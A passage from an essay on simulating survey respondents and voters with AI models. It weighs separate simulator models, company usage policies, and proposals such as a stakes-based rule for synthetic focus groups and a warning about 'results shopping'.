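A model that isn't used as an assistant can avoid the conflict between "should be" and "is". Its developer can train it to match how people actually answer, as Spectrum Tuning and training on survey results already do with open models. The developer can also restrict the form of its output. For example, a model that returns only probabilities for survey options can cover the whole range of opinion without being able to write propaganda.

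Company policies limit the data such a model can be trained on. OpenAI bans using its models' outputs to train alternatives to its own models or services, and it's unclear whether a survey simulator would count as one. Anthropic requires prior authorisation to train any AI model on its models' outputs. A developer could instead use survey answers, text from open models or, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, more text written by the target population.

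This position works best for groups that surveys already cover. Recruiting enough members of a small violent movement could cost too much for a product with few customers.

A separate model may solve much of the accuracy problem, but the developer would still have to decide who should have access to it. If the model simulated people accurately, it would also work very well for testing propaganda, even if it returned only survey answers. Releasing its parameters would let anyone use it privately, while keeping it on a server would require someone to vet its users.

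### Asking people instead of simulating them

The most restrictive position is that nobody should simulate people who could be asked directly. Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, imagines a campaign manager who, the morning after a debate, asks an AI model what undecided voters think. The answer may be right, but "no voter actually gave it". Porter accepts that such predictions can be useful but objects to treating them as evidence of what voters believe.

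A simulation might also change the opinion it is supposed to describe. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries about politicians who use AI to learn what the public thinks and then reflect it back. If a simulation wrongly showed that almost everyone in a party supports a policy, the party's leaders might stop arguing about it, and the members who oppose it might conclude that they are alone.

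*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less absolute rule for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. The rule depends first on the party's purpose. A party may want to understand how voters form opinions together, by watching them argue, hesitate and adopt one another's words, or it may want to choose between messages or strategies. The paper rules out simulation for the first purpose, however low the stakes, because simulated participants agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views.

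The rule for using simulations to choose between messages depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much data about real voters went into the simulation. Personas that a model invents from a short prompt use almost none. Synthetic populations, built to match the known make-up of an electorate, use more, and digital twins use the most.

| Purpose | Low stakes | Higher stakes | Highest stakes |
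|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how voters form opinions together | Real people | Real people | Real people |
| Choosing between messages | Invented personas acceptable for internal use | Simulation based on data about real voters | Simulation may suggest what to test, but real people must confirm the result |

Using a simulation to brainstorm slogans at a political party's internal meeting would be low-stakes. Deciding whether to ally with another party is so risky that, as Novelli told Karpas, a party shouldn't base the decision on a simulation at all.

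Novelli and colleagues also warn about "results shopping", in which a faction repeats a simulation until it gets the result it wants. This is much easier than with real focus groups because simulations cost so little. If each run has a 10% chance of favouring the faction's proposal by luck, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one favourable result. A party could reduce the problem by deciding in advance how many runs to do and keeping all the results.

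Hybrid groups would put an extreme persona in front of real people. Novelli and colleagues describe adding an AI participant who argues for a minority or controversial view that nobody in the group holds. That could show how people respond to the view without making anyone defend it in public. But the AI would have to argue and adapt to replies, which is the kind of output developers have most reason to restrict. If it argued well, whoever ran the group might also persuade some of the people they meant only to observe.

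Company rules already limit campaign uses. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a campaign to summarise polls for internal use, analyse data and draft a speech for a person to deliver. A campaign may not produce messages for different segments of voters, even if a person reviews each one, or use the models to decide which voters get which message. Showing two versions of a speech to simulated voters therefore seems acceptable, but writing and testing a separate advertisement for each of 50 groups does not. Anthropic used to ban all campaign and lobbying content, but narrowed the ban to deceptive and disruptive uses after users complained that it blocked legitimate policy research.

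Voters may want stricter limits than either company. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) surveyed more than 7,600 Americans for *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* and found that people generally dislike the use of AI in campaigns. The paper distinguishes between using AI to run a campaign, to reach voters and to deceive them. A simulated focus group falls into the first category, as long as the party doesn't present its results as the opinions of real voters.

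A complete ban on simulating people who could be asked would also cause problems. Pollsters would have to try out every badly worded question on real respondents, and researchers would have to show hateful material to people it might distress. It would also be unclear whom the ban covers. Researchers could in principle ask members of a violent movement, but many are hard to find or refuse to talk. Researchers also couldn't check the simulations that the ban still allowed, because they would have no answers from the real people to compare them with.
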